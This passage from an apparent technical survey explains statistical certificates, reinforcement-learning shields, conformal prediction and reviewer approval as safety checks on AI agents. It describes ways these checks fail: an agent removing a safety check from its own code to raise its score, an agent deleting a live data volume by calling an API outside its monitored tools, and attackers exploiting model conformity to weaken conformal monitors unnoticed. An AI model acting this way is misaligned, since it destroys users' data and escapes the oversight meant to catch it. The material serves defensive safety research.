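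More data would help much more. For a test with a fixed number of comparisons, Wu and colleagues show that a change with a true improvement of μ passes with probability at least 1 − β if the number of comparisons n satisfies:

n > (2/μ²) × (√ln(1/α) + √ln(1/β))²

At a fixed 5% level, about 2,110 comparisons are enough to approve an improvement of 0.1 at least 90% of the time. Under the shared budget, the tenth attempt needs about 3,680 and the thousandth about 6,310. An agent can therefore keep improving under one budget if it can run gradually larger tests. But Wu and colleagues prove that if the number of comparisons stays capped in the simulated setting, the agent will eventually stop adopting changes, although the proof gives no useful estimate of when.

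They also applied the rule to a real learning system, an image classifier trained on ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 categories. Each test used 25,000 random draws from a pool of images. The first change continued training with a lower learning rate, which makes each adjustment to the model smaller. Only the new version was right on 3,941 draws, and only the old one on 954, so the system adopted the change. The second change lowered the rate again and scored 0.43 points higher on the development images. But on the test draws, only the new version was right 401 times and only the old one 405 times, so the system rejected the change.

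A later test on separate images confirmed that the first change had raised accuracy from 65.4% to 77.4% and that the second would have added only 0.04 points. The comparisons took about half a minute per test, while training the three candidates in each round took about 70 minutes, so certification can add little time when training is slow. But this was a single run with two decisions, and ordinary 5% significance tests would have led to the same decisions.

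### What a higher score leaves out

The certificate covers only the score the designer chose. An agent that removes a slow backup check from its own code might finish more tasks and receive a valid certificate for the change. Wu and colleagues state that their guarantee doesn't limit rare catastrophic losses.

A self-modification can also raise an agent's score while making it less reliable on new data. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, give the example of a learner that fits curves to data and adds another term whenever that raises its own measure of success. Each step looks like an improvement, but without a limit the curves can become flexible enough to fit almost anything, and a good fit to past data is then little evidence of how the learner will do on new cases. Wang and colleagues therefore require a minimum gain on separate data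 and cap the model's flexibility according to how much data there is.

A designer could also test that the new version is no worse at avoiding harm. Similarly, Schmidhuber's machine may adopt a rewrite after proving that the rewrite won't make things worse. Such a proof allows no loss, but a statistical test usually has to allow a small margin of loss, and these margins can accumulate. Ten updates that each make an agent 1% less reliable leave it almost 10% less reliable. Feng, Emerson and Simon studied this problem in self-updating medical software in 2021 and called it bio-creep. Comparing every new version with the original, as well as with the latest one, would keep the total loss within a single margin.

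## Shields: blocking actions whose risk is too high

The tests in the previous section determine which version of an agent may run. Once that version is running, a shield checks each action before it takes effect. The shield computes the action's risk from a model of the environment, so it doesn't rely on the agent's own confidence. It can allow actions that carry some risk, whereas a proof would have to rule that risk out.

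### Computing the risk of an action

Shields for learning agents come from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Researchers usually describe the agent's surroundings as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, the actions available in each, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and the rewards. The probabilities depend only on the current state and the action. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions.

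The designer marks some states as unsafe. For every other state s, the shield computes V(s), the lowest achievable probability of later reaching an unsafe state. This is the probability if the agent makes the safest choice at every step from then on. The risk of an action a is the average of V over the states it may lead to, weighted by their probabilities:

risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′)

V is 1 in an unsafe state, and elsewhere V(s) is the risk of the safest action in s.

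Suppose an agent has to free up disk space, and the unsafe state is the permanent loss of live data. It has three options:

- Archiving old files goes wrong 2% of the time, and the best recovery then fails 5% of the time. The risk is 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001.
- Moving a database goes wrong 8% of the time, with the same chance of recovery. The risk is 0.08 × 0.05 = 0.004.
- Deleting a volume together with its backups destroys live data 20% of the time, and no recovery is possible. The risk is 0.2.

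The first two figures assume that the agent will attempt the recovery if something goes wrong.

### The all-or-nothing shield

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) brought shields to reinforcement learning. Its shield ignores probabilities. It treats the environment as an opponent that can choose any outcome the model allows, and works out which states would let that opponent force a violation. It then blocks every action that could lead to one of those states. The shield therefore has to act early. If a car is heading for a cliff, for example, the shield has to slow it down while braking can still prevent the fall.

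The shield can give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, or it can let the agent choose and replace any unsafe choice. The second option suits an agent that writes commands, because nobody can list every command it might write. Either way, the shield's model of the environment can be coarse, as long as it includes everything the real environment might do that affects safety.

The drawback is that the shield blocks an action however small its risk. In the disk example, it would block all three options, since each could end in the loss of live data.

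### Absolute and relative limits

A probabilistic shield allows actions with a small risk. The simplest version sets an absolute limit on that risk. With a limit of 0.01, the agent may archive the files or move the database, but it may not delete the volume.

Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, judge each action against the safest one available. Their shield allows an action a if:

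δ × risk(s, a) ≤ V(s)

Here δ sets how strict the shield is and is unrelated to the chance that a certificate's assumptions fail. With δ = 0.1, an action may be at most ten times as risky as the safest one. The safest option in the example has a risk of 0.001, so the cutoff is 0.01, and the shield again allows the first two options and blocks the third. With δ = 0.5, the cutoff falls to 0.002, and the shield allows only archiving.

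The two rules give different results when every action is dangerous. Suppose the disk is failing and the three options now have risks of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9. The absolute limit blocks all three, leaving the agent no permitted action, which is why Jansen and colleagues chose a relative rule. But with δ = 0.1, the relative rule allows all three, because ten times the lowest risk, 0.3, is more than 1. It blocks nothing whenever the safest action has a risk of 0.1 or more. The relative rule can also be too strict. If one action has no risk, it blocks every action that has any, even one in a billion.

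*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) combines the two ideas. Its shield applies an absolute limit on risk when at least one action meets it. Otherwise, it allows only actions whose risk is within a small margin of the safest action's. With the paper's limit of 5% and margin of one percentage point, the agent with the failing disk could take only the option with a risk of 0.3.

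That makes sense for an aircraft, which can't stop in midair. A software agent can often stop and ask, so it has good reason to consult a person when the shield blocks every action. The model should still include waiting as an action with its own risk, because waiting is dangerous when the disk is failing.

### Why a limit on each step is not enough

An action's risk is computed on the assumption that the agent will make the safest choices afterwards, but the shield doesn't force it to. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three steps. At each of the first two, the agent can take a safe route or a shortcut that fails 10% of the time. The last step fails 10% of the time whatever the agent does.

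Suppose the limit is 0.2. When the agent reaches either shortcut, the risk of taking it is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19, so the shield allows it. But an agent that takes both has a total risk of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.19 = 0.271. The second shortcut is acceptable only if the agent skipped the first, and a shield based only on the current state can't check that.

A short lookahead causes a similar problem. To save computation, many shields count only the violations that could happen within a fixed number of steps. Brorholt and colleagues tested this with a choice between two 100-step roads, one safe and the other risky but more rewarding. With a lookahead of 75 steps or fewer, the agent learned to take the risky road and came to harm in 40.1% of episodes (complete runs of the task), despite the 5% limit. With a lookahead of 100 steps, it took the safe road and came to no harm.

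A shield could instead assume that the agent will make the worst possible choices later. That would keep the total risk within the limit, but Jansen and colleagues warn that it may leave the agent with no permitted action. In Heck and colleagues' experiments, a shield that made this kind of assumption was about as restrictive as the all-or-nothing one.

### A risk budget for the whole episode

Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, solve the problem by giving the agent a risk budget, which becomes part of the state:

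1. The budget starts at the limit for the whole episode.
2. With each action, the agent assigns a new budget to every state the action might lead to. The average of these, weighted by their probabilities, may not exceed the current budget.
3. No state may receive a budget below its lowest achievable risk, so an unsafe state always receives 1.

In the shortcut example, the agent starts with a budget of 0.2. If it takes the first shortcut, it fails 10% of the time, and failure requires a budget of 1. The budget q for the other 90% has to satisfy 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × q ≤ 0.2, so q is at most 0.111. The second shortcut requires 0.19, so the agent can't take it every time, though it could take it at random about 12% of the time. If the agent skips the first shortcut, it keeps its budget of 0.2 and may take the second.

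The probability of a violation can't exceed the starting budget, because the budget never rises on average and equals 1 whenever a violation happens. This bound holds both during and after training.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that, with this budget, the best policy the shield allows earns as much as the best policy that meets the limit, if the shield uses the exact lowest achievable risks. In practice the shield uses upper bounds on those risks. As the bounds get tighter, the best allowed policy's reward approaches that same optimum, provided that some policy is strictly safer than the limit requires.

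This result seems to conflict with a theorem of Heck and colleagues, who prove that for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, some environments have no shield that both guarantees the limit and leaves every safe policy unchanged. Suppose a coin toss sends the agent to one of two rooms, each with a safe action and a fatal one, and the limit is 50%. A policy that chooses the fatal action in only one room meets the limit. A shield that leaves every such policy unchanged has to allow the fatal action in both rooms, and an agent that takes it in both always dies. The agent enters only one room per episode, so the shield can't detect what the agent would have done in the other.

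The budget avoids this difficulty by making the agent commit, before the toss, to how much risk it will take in each room. The agent can assign all the risk to one room or divide it between the two, but it can't use the full amount in both. Heck and colleagues' theorem applies to shields that receive no such commitment and use only the history so far and the agent's next proposed action.

For those shields, Heck and colleagues offer a compromise. They start with a shield that allows only the safest actions and go through a log of situations and choices. They add a choice to the permitted set only if the worst policy the enlarged set allows would still meet the limit. The result depends on the order of the log, since an early addition can leave too little room under the limit for a more useful later one. Another version builds the log while the agent works, but updates the shield only between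 episodes, because updating it during an episode could break the guarantee.

### Test results

The experiments used games and simulated control tasks. Jansen and colleagues tested their relative rule on the arcade game PAC-MAN, where the player collects dots and avoids ghosts. Over 300 training episodes with one ghost, the shield raised the win rate from 4% to 84%. With three ghosts, the win rate rose only from 1% to 7%, and with four the agent never won, though its average score improved. The shield calculated risk ten steps ahead, which wasn't enough to stop the ghosts from surrounding the player.

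Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested the risk budget on media streaming, two grid worlds with bombs, two bridge crossings over lava, and PAC-MAN, with limits from 0.1% to 5%. The shielded agent stayed within these limits throughout training and earned more reward than agents trained with PPO-Lagrangian and CPO, two standard methods that build the safety constraint into the learning process. On the bridge crossings, the shielded agent learned much more slowly than an unshielded agent, which headed straight for the goal across the lava.

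Heck and colleagues compared several kinds of shield on a slippery corridor, a battery-powered system and two drone deliveries. The table gives results for an agent that pursued reward and ignored safety. Each pair of figures gives the probability of reaching an unsafe state, then the share of actions the shield allowed. The per-step shield limits the risk a single action may add, and the whole-episode shield is the one built from a log.

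| Task | Limit | Risk without a shield | All-or-nothing | Per-step | Whole-episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 10% | 12.5% | 0%, 2.0% | 0%, 2.0% | 10.0%, 20.2% |
| Battery | 5% | 47.9% | 0%, 77.1% | 47.9%, about 100% | 5.0%, 84.8% |
| Small drone | 5% | 24.0% | 0%, 20.7% | 0.1%, 21.1% | 5.0%, 25.9% |
| Large drone | 20% | 91.2% | 0%, 16.0% | 13.9%, 91.5% | 20.0%, 74.3% |

The per-step shield often behaved like the all-or-nothing shield or like no shield at all. In the battery task it blocked almost nothing, and the risk was more than nine times the limit. In the large drone task it met the limit and allowed more actions than the whole-episode shield, but its design did not guarantee this result. The whole-episode shield always met the limit, but it sometimes allowed only slightly more actions than the all-or-nothing shield. It allowed no more when an agent chose its actions at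 random in the small drone task.

### Learning the probabilities from data

All these guarantees assume that the model's probabilities are right. Designers often have to estimate them, and a rare failure may not appear in a small sample. After ten trials without a failure, a shield that uses the observed frequency would assign the action zero risk, although a 95% confidence interval for the probability of failure runs from 0 to about 31%.

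Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, deal with this by learning an interval for each transition probability. Their shield uses the risk budget, but computes risk from the worst probabilities the intervals allow. More data narrows the intervals, so the shield can permit more actions. After 20,000 trials without a failure, the same 95% interval would reach only about 0.02%. The shield's intervals have to be somewhat wider, because the overall confidence level must hold for all of them at once.

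The tests used two versions each of media streaming, a grid world with bombs, and PAC-MAN. The robust shield met the safety limits, while a shield that used the observed frequencies often broke them when samples were few. The robust shield's rewards were low at first and approached those of a shield with a perfect model as the data grew. In one version of PAC-MAN, small samples left the intervals so wide that no shield could meet the limit. The evaluation used only 15 episodes per run, too few to confirm a strict limit, so the proof supports the guarantee better than these tests do.

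The guarantee now depends on several further assumptions:

- All the true probabilities lie within their intervals. The tests used an overall confidence of 95%.
- The designer can sample every action in every state that matters for safety, usually in a simulator that matches the real environment.
- A finite set of states captures everything relevant to safety.
- The designer knows which transitions are possible, or knows a minimum probability for any transition that is. Otherwise, no number of samples can show that an unseen outcome is impossible.

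The first assumption can contribute most of the residual risk. If the shield limits violations to 1% per episode and its intervals are wrong with probability 5%, the bound is 6% before counting the other assumptions. Every episode relies on the same intervals, so the episodes would also share any errors in them.

The second assumption requires a lot of data. The media-streaming model has 1,040 states and two actions, so 20,000 samples of each combination come to almost 42 million simulated steps.

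Brorholt and colleagues update the shield while the agent learns in the real environment, without a simulator. They still assume that the designer knows which transitions are possible. Their agent ignores the shield and picks a random action in 5% of its training steps, because a strict shield could otherwise keep it from ever discovering that an unfamiliar route is safe. In a test on avoiding collisions between aircraft, the agent found an imperfect route early, and the robust shield kept it there because the less explored alternatives looked riskier, so the final policy was unsafe in about 8% of episodes, despite the 5% limit. Learning by trial is reasonable when a violation does little damage, but not when the action is as harmful as deleting production data.

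### Shields for agents that use software tools

The size of the state space limits what a shield can cover. Jansen and colleagues' largest PAC-MAN model had about 10^12 states without the dots, which affect the score but not safety, and would have had about 10^50 with them. To handle the version without dots, they looked only ten steps ahead and treated each ghost separately, and the computation still took about six hours on one processor. The PAC-MAN model for the risk budget and Heck and colleagues' larger drone task each had roughly 100,000 states.

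An agent with open-ended software tools has a worse problem, because nobody has a model of its environment. The model's state would include the contents of every file, the settings of outside services and what other people are doing with them, and its actions would include any command the agent can write. A language model could estimate the missing probabilities, but the shield would then have the same calibration problems as the threshold rule.

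A designer could still model one narrow tool, such as a deletion tool. The model may only need to track whether any service uses the volume and whether a backup exists elsewhere, which gives four states. With so few states, a shield would do little more than enforce a rule against deleting a volume that is in use or has no separate backup. A shield is more useful when risk builds up over a sequence of steps, as in a data migration where each stage makes it harder to go back.

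Even a narrow model can leave out an important connection. If a model had treated staging and production at PocketOS as separate, it would have predicted no risk to live data from deleting the staging volume, and the shield would have allowed the deletion. The list of unsafe states can also be incomplete, like any specification. The shield also has to check the agent's calls to every tool that can do the damage. The PocketOS agent called Railway's API directly, so a shield that checked only the coding agent's built-in tools might have missed the request.

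Shields therefore suit robots, games and industrial controls better than general software agents, at least for now. If there is no model, a designer can instead use past cases to set a cutoff, as conformal methods do.

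## Conformal certificates: acting under a bounded error rate

A conformal method uses a record of past cases to set a cutoff that limits how often an agent will be wrong on new ones. It needs no model of the environment, and it works with any source of confidence scores, even a badly calibrated language model. But the designer has to assume that the new cases resemble the old ones.

### Setting the cutoff

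The most widely used version is split conformal prediction, which Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, explain for practitioners. Suppose an agent has to work out which storage volume a user means by "the old test volume". The designer has n past requests that played no part in training the model, and knows the right answer to each. The procedure has four steps:

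1. Score each past case. A common score is 1 minus the probability the model gave to the right answer, so a high score means the model did badly.
2. Sort the scores from lowest to highest.
3. Choose an error rate α, and take as the cutoff the score at rank ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up.
4. For a new request, score every possible answer in the same way and keep each one whose score is no higher than the cutoff.

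With n = 99 and α = 0.05, the rank is 100 × 0.95 = 95, so the cutoff is the 95th score. Suppose that score is 0.8. The agent then keeps every volume the model gives a probability of at least 0.2. If the model gives 0.70 to one volume, 0.25 to another and 0.05 to a third, the agent keeps the first two.

This works because the score of the new request's right answer can be ranked together with the 99 old scores. If the new request comes from the same source as the old ones, that score is equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks. The cutoff drops the right answer only if its score is among the five highest, which has a probability of 5%. Ties can only lower this probability.

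The argument doesn't require the model's probabilities to be accurate. Angelopoulos and Bates note that even if the scores were random noise, the method would meet its target by keeping a large random selection of answers. A poor model therefore leaves the agent with more candidate answers, so the agent has to ask more often.

A short record is a harder problem, because n cases can't support a useful cutoff for α below 1/(n + 1). With 99 cases and α = 0.01, the cutoff is the 99th score, which is the highest. For any smaller α, the cutoff would be a 100th score, which doesn't exist, so the agent has to keep every answer. An error rate of one in a million needs 999,999 past cases with known answers, which nobody will have for a rare and destructive action.

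The 5% is also an average over the sets of cases the designer might have collected. An unlucky sample of 99 cases can make the cutoff too strict. For about 2.5% of samples of that size, the cutoff would keep the right answer less than 90% of the time. A designer can guard against this by collecting more cases or aiming for a lower α than the task requires.

### A robot that asks for help

Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, applied the method to agents that plan with language models. Suppose a person tells a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave, and a metal bowl and a plastic one are on the counter. In their system, KnowNo, the language model writes four possible plans, and the software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model gives each option a probability, and a conformal cutoff removes the unlikely ones. The robot carries out the plan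 if only one remains, and asks the person to choose if several do.

As long as the person answers correctly, the robot ends up with the right plan in at least 1 − α of tasks. Ren and colleagues used 400 past cases and adjusted the cutoff so that this would hold for their particular sample with 99% confidence. Labeling the cases took about an hour and a half for single-step tasks and four hours for longer ones.

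In a task with several steps, what the robot does at one step affects what it sees at the next, so the steps are not independent draws from the same source. Ren and colleagues therefore treat the whole task as one case and base its score on the step where the model gave the right action the lowest probability. If the right action at that step passes the cutoff, so do the right actions at all the other steps, and a single guarantee covers the whole plan.

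In a test with a real robot in an office kitchen, the target rate for choosing an acceptable plan was 85%. KnowNo settled on an acceptable plan in 87% of tasks and asked for help in 67%. A robot that never asked chose an acceptable plan in 62%. A rule that treated the model's probabilities as accurate, tuned to the same success rate as KnowNo, asked for help in 81%. When GPT-3.5 replaced the original model in a test without the physical robot, plan success stayed at 87%, but the robot would have asked for help in 86% of tasks. The guarantee covers the choice of plan, not its execution, and the real robot completed 76% of the kitchen tasks.

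KnowNo's main weakness is that it asks too many questions. In a food-sorting test with a target of 75%, the robot asked at least once in 92% of the trials. Later work has mostly tried to reduce the number of questions. *Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction* (2024) has a team of robots choose their actions in a different order before asking the user. In two of five scenarios where several actions had survived the cutoff, reordering left only one.

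Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (2025), in *CoFineLLM*, changed the model instead, training a small language model with a penalty whenever a wrong action passed the cutoff along with the right one. In a simulated grid world with a 95% target, the model needed help at 9.7% of steps, compared with 12.7% after ordinary training. It finished 49.8% of missions without any help, compared with 41.2%, and the share of correct plans stayed at 98.7%.

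### Keeping the right answer and avoiding wrong actions

KnowNo guarantees a minimum coverage, which is how often the right plan survives the cutoff, but this doesn't directly limit how often the robot is wrong when it acts without asking. Suppose coverage is 95% over 1,000 tasks, so the cutoff drops the right plan in 50. The robot asks in 800 tasks and acts alone in 200. If 40 of the 50 failures are among those 200, 20% of its unaided actions are wrong. In general, the error rate among unaided actions can be as high as the miss rate α divided by the share of tasks in which the agent acts alone, here 5%/20%, or 25%.

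*Introspective Planning* (Liang, Zhang and Fisac, 2024) found a large gap of this kind when it retested KnowNo with GPT-4 Turbo on household tasks that included safety hazards. With a target of 85%, KnowNo kept the right plan among its options in 84.5% of tasks. But when it acted without asking for help, it was wrong 35.3% of the time. It also asked for help in 51.3% of the tasks with clear instructions.

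Their own system first looks up worked examples of reasoning about similar tasks. With the same conformal target, it was wrong in 21.6% of the cases where it was certain and asked needlessly in 6.4% of the clear ones. Without the conformal cutoff, the system had no guarantee, but those rates fell further, to 3.8% and zero. A method with a guarantee can therefore make more mistakes than one without.

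For an agent that can delete data, the error rate among the actions it takes matters more than coverage. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) bounds the equivalent rate for question answering, where the system either gives one answer or abstains. The method counts how many past answers each candidate cutoff would have accepted and how many of those were wrong. It then computes an upper confidence limit on each cutoff's error rate and chooses the loosest cutoff whose limit is at most α.

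Suppose a cutoff accepts 1,000 past answers, of which 10 are wrong. The observed error rate is 1%, but the true rate may be higher. If the designer compares ten cutoffs and wants 95% confidence in the final choice, each cutoff gets a tenth of the 5% allowed chance of error, or 0.5%. The upper limit on this cutoff's true error rate is then about 2.1%, so it meets a target of 3% but not 2%. The proof requires the designer to fix the candidate cutoffs in advance and divide the 5% among them. The paper's algorithm does neither, so anyone who wants the guarantee should follow the theorem instead.

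Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, make a related criticism of a 2024 method by Yadkori and colleagues, which limited only the chance that a model both answers and is wrong. If that limit is 5% and the model answers 10% of questions, half its answers could be wrong. Xu and colleagues instead bound the share of the model's answers that are correct. For example, suppose a model would get 60% of questions right if it answered them all. If it answers only half of them and keeps 75% of its right answers, then 90% of the answers it gives are right (0.75 × 0.6/0.5).

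The derivation treats the model's accuracy on past cases as its true accuracy, although it is only an estimate. In tests on six datasets with small models, 75% of the answers given were correct on average. That may be a useful improvement for a chatbot, but an agent that was wrong about a quarter of its deletions would be unusable. Both methods filter the model's output without retraining it to abstain.

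### Acting only if every plausible state is safe

A list of possible answers doesn't suit every action. Before an agent deletes a folder, it needs to know whether the facts make the deletion safe. *SafeCommit*, published in August 2026, therefore applies the conformal cutoff to possible states of the world:

1. The system lists states that could be true, given the agent's memory, what it observes, the results of its tools and the rules it works under.
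2. It removes any state that contradicts hard evidence, such as one with an impossible timestamp.
3. It scores how badly each remaining state fits the evidence, and drops those above the cutoff. The cutoff comes from past cases in which the true state is known.
4. It permits an action only if the action is safe in every state that is left.
5. If no action qualifies, it runs a check and starts again. When no check is worth running or the budget runs out, it waits, passes the decision to someone else, or abstains.

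The system can merge states in which the same proposed actions are safe, because they lead to the same decision, so it doesn't need a complete description of each state. For a deletion, it may only have to track who owns the folder, where the path leads, whether the folder is protected, and whether the deletion can be undone.

In the earlier example of an agent that must delete temporary files and email a completion note, three states remain after the cutoff. The agent's memory may be right, the folder may now hold shared results, or the recipient's address may be wrong. The agent can't delete the files while the folder may hold shared results, or send the email while the address may be wrong. It can check who owns the folder and whether the path links elsewhere. If this rules out shared results, the agent can delete the files, provided that is safe in the other two states. It still has to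 look up the recipient before sending the email.

To choose checks that help unblock an action, the agent in *SafeCommit* estimates how much of the blocking states' weight each check would remove, then divides by the check's cost. A quick look at who owns the folder therefore ranks above a long conversation with the user that would settle the same point. It also ranks above a quick check that would reveal a lot about the folder's contents but nothing about whether the deletion is safe.

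The bound on unsafe actions follows from two ways of losing the true state. Let β be the probability that the true state never made it onto the list. If it did, the cutoff drops it with probability at most α. The probability that it is missing from the final set is therefore at most:

β + (1 − β)α ≤ α + β

If the true state is in the final set, every action the system permits is safe in that state, so the system can act unsafely only when the true state is missing. Hence:

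P(unsafe action) ≤ α + β

With α = 5% and β = 2%, the bound is 7%, or 6.9% without the rounding in the last step. This has the same form as the bound δ + ε on residual risk. Past cases can set α, but β depends on whether the system listed the right possibility, and a better cutoff doesn't reduce it. If the PocketOS agent's list had omitted a volume shared between staging and production, the system could have certified the deletion.

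The proof also assumes that the system knows which actions are safe in each state and that the 5% limit holds when the agent stops checking. The system rebuilds its set after every check, so the cutoff could drop the true state in any round, and calibrating a single round wouldn't establish the limit for all of them. When α is below 1/(n + 1), the implementation mistakenly uses the highest past score as the cutoff instead of keeping every state. With 99 past cases and α = 0.1%, this cutoff guarantees only that the error rate is at most 1%, ten times the stated limit. The mistake didn't affect the published tests, which used 2,000 past cases and an α of at least 1%.

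### What SafeCommit achieved in simulation

The tests used a simulator in which each case had three to six possible states and three possible actions. The agent's memory was out of date, contradictory or planted by an attacker, or its permissions had changed. There were ten runs of 4,000 test cases each. α was 5%, and the agent could make at most two checks.

| Rule | Unsafe actions | Tasks completed | Held back | Checks per case |
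|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act on the state that fits best | 41.2% | 58.8% | 0% | 0 |
| Make one random check, then act | 4.8% | 95.2% | 0% | 0.64 |
| Hold back if the evidence conflicts | 19.2% | 48.1% | 32.7% | 0 |
| SafeCommit without checks | 2.5% | 44.7% | 52.8% | 0 |
| SafeCommit | 2.6% | 97.4% | 0% | 0.55 |

SafeCommit cut unsafe actions from 41.2% to 2.6%. Without checks it was just as safe, but it held back from acting in 52.8% of cases. One random check of the evidence, with no certificate, removed most of the unsafe actions. The certificate and a better choice of checks roughly halved the rest. They helped most when memories contradicted each other, where the random check left 8.2% of actions unsafe and SafeCommit left 1.2%.

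A separate experiment deliberately removed the true state from the list. When it was missing in about 10% of cases, unsafe actions rose from 2.6% to 10.1%, within the bound of 15.1%, but the agent still never abstained. A possibility that isn't on the list can't make the agent cautious, so monitoring its abstention rate could not have exposed the problem.

These tests involved no deployed agent. The simulator supplied the list of states, the correct verdict on each action and checks that never gave a wrong result, which would be the hardest parts to get right in a real system. The results show that the rule works as designed when its inputs are good. They don't indicate how large β would be for a language model that has to list the possible states itself.

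### An average can hide the dangerous cases

A conformal guarantee holds on average over cases, so an agent can meet a 95% target and still fail often in the cases that matter most. Suppose 90% of its requests concern test volumes and 10% concern production. If the cutoff keeps the right answer 99% of the time for test volumes and 59% of the time for production, the average is 0.9 × 99% + 0.1 × 59% = 95%, even though the cutoff excludes the right answer for 41% of production requests.

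The simple score described above tends to produce this pattern. Angelopoulos and Bates report that it gives the shortest lists of answers on average, but covers hard groups of cases too rarely and easy ones too often.

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, explain that the guarantee cannot hold for each individual case without assumptions about how the data arise. If cases vary continuously, the agent never sees exactly the same one twice, so its record cannot rule out that the next case is an exception. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) likewise states that any method guaranteeing strict coverage in every case, whatever the data, would have to give trivial answers. An agent using such a method would keep every option and always ask.

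As a compromise, a designer can set a separate cutoff for each group of cases, such as production deletions. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) lists this among the ways to relax the impossible goal. But each group then needs its own record of past cases. *SafeCommit* warns against using a cutoff from reversible file edits for financial transactions. If the company has only nine past production deletions, the smallest error rate it can support for them is 1/10. The groups in which an error would do the most damage often have the fewest past cases, so this approach often can't support a low error rate for them.

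### When new cases differ from the old ones

The guarantee also requires the old and new cases to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Independent cases from one unchanging source meet this condition. A company breaks it by giving the agent a new tool or model, or by using the agent for a different kind of work. The agent can also break it by its own actions, for example by cleaning up the easy volumes first and leaving only the confusing ones.

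A planner can still work well when conditions change. Wang and colleagues tested their robot planner on 80 missions with unfamiliar objects and a different grid, using the old cutoff, and it produced correct plans in 98.1% of them, though nothing guaranteed this result. If only the mix of cases changes, and the designer knows how it has changed, giving more weight to the past cases that resemble the new ones can restore the guarantee.

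Reweighting can't solve a problem that arises when agents read each other's messages. In *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, Hu and Su (2026) set a cutoff targeting 90% coverage for four small open models answering multiple-choice questions alone. When they then showed each model a made-up conversation in which several other agents gave the same wrong answer, coverage fell to 74%. The questions hadn't changed, so there was nothing to reweight. The models had become less confident in the right answer. When the other agents disagreed among themselves or were all correct, coverage rose above the target.

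Coverage again fell much further on some questions than on average. Hu and Su combined the four models into one system and looked at questions where it was unsure but its cutoff normally still kept the right answer. Coverage of these questions fell from 87% to 47%. An attacker could find such questions without knowing the answers, by targeting the 10% on which the system reported the least confidence. This could cut coverage of those questions from 92% to 52%, while overall coverage fell only from 90% to 86%, a drop that someone monitoring the overall figure might not notice.

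Lost coverage can also lead to wrong actions. *From Debate to Decision* (2026) proposes a rule for groups of models that debate a question: act if one answer remains after the cutoff, and otherwise pass the question to a person. Its ethics statement says the method doesn't guarantee safety for individual cases or subgroups. Hu and Su report that the rule originally caught 81.9% of the cases in which the group had agreed on a wrong answer. When they rebuilt it and applied the same pressure, the combined system acted on the wrong answer in 12.1% of the questions where the pressure had changed its answer from right to wrong. For Qwen2.5-32B alone, the largest model they tested, the figure was 71.4%.

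The models differed widely. Gemma-2-9B, one of the four small models, kept its 90% coverage when it had its own cutoff. Newer models may resist this pressure better, but Hu and Su found that neither size nor confidence protected a model. They recommend testing how often a model changes its answer under pressure before choosing it for such a system.

Setting the cutoff on cases that include the pressure brought coverage back to 90%, but the system then acted alone on only 3.6% of questions, compared with 44.6% in normal conditions. This fix also requires the designer to know in advance what kind of pressure the agents will face. A harness could instead base the certificate on the answer a model gives before it reads the other agents' messages. That would match the conditions under which the designer set the cutoff, but the agent could no longer act on anything useful the others had found.

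## Approval by a person or by a second model

When an agent has too few past cases to set a conformal cutoff, it can still ask a person or a second model to approve the action. An approval is easy to get, but it doesn't include the approver's reasoning. It shows that the approver received some description of the action and allowed it. It is evidence of safety only if the approver would probably have stopped a harmful action.

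### A reviewer who misses some of the harm

The earlier asking rule assumed a reviewer who always recognizes harm. Suppose instead that the reviewer stops only a share d of harmful actions, and still lets every harmless one through. As before, p is the probability that the action is harmless, B the gain if it is, L the loss if it isn't, and c the cost of asking. The reviewer misses a harmful action with probability (1 − p)(1 − d), so asking is worth:

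pB − c − (1 − p)(1 − d)L

Acting alone is worth pB − (1 − p)L. Asking is better if the expected harm it prevents, (1 − p)dL, is larger than c. The chance of harm therefore has to satisfy:

1 − p > c / (dL)

In a study described below, people caught 13.6% of harmful actions and a classifier caught 89%. At those rates, with c = 1 and L = 1,000, asking a person is worthwhile only if the chance of harm exceeds 0.74%, and asking the classifier only if it exceeds 0.11%.

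A weak reviewer also makes asking worse compared with refraining, because some harmful actions will get through. Asking is better than refraining when:

p > [c + (1 − d)L] / [B + (1 − d)L]

If B = 10, this cutoff is 0.1 for a perfect reviewer, 0.925 for d = 0.89 and 0.990 for d = 0.136. With the weakest reviewer, the agent should ask only when p is between about 0.990 and 0.993. An agent that is 95% sure should refrain, since asking would lose 34.7 on average. A designer who wrongly assumes the reviewer is perfect would have the agent ask.

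An approval can be weak evidence that an action is safe. Suppose 1% of the actions an agent proposes are harmful. If the reviewer catches 13.6% of harmful actions, 0.87% of the actions it approves are still harmful. If it catches 89%, the share falls to 0.11%.

### How often people stop a dangerous command

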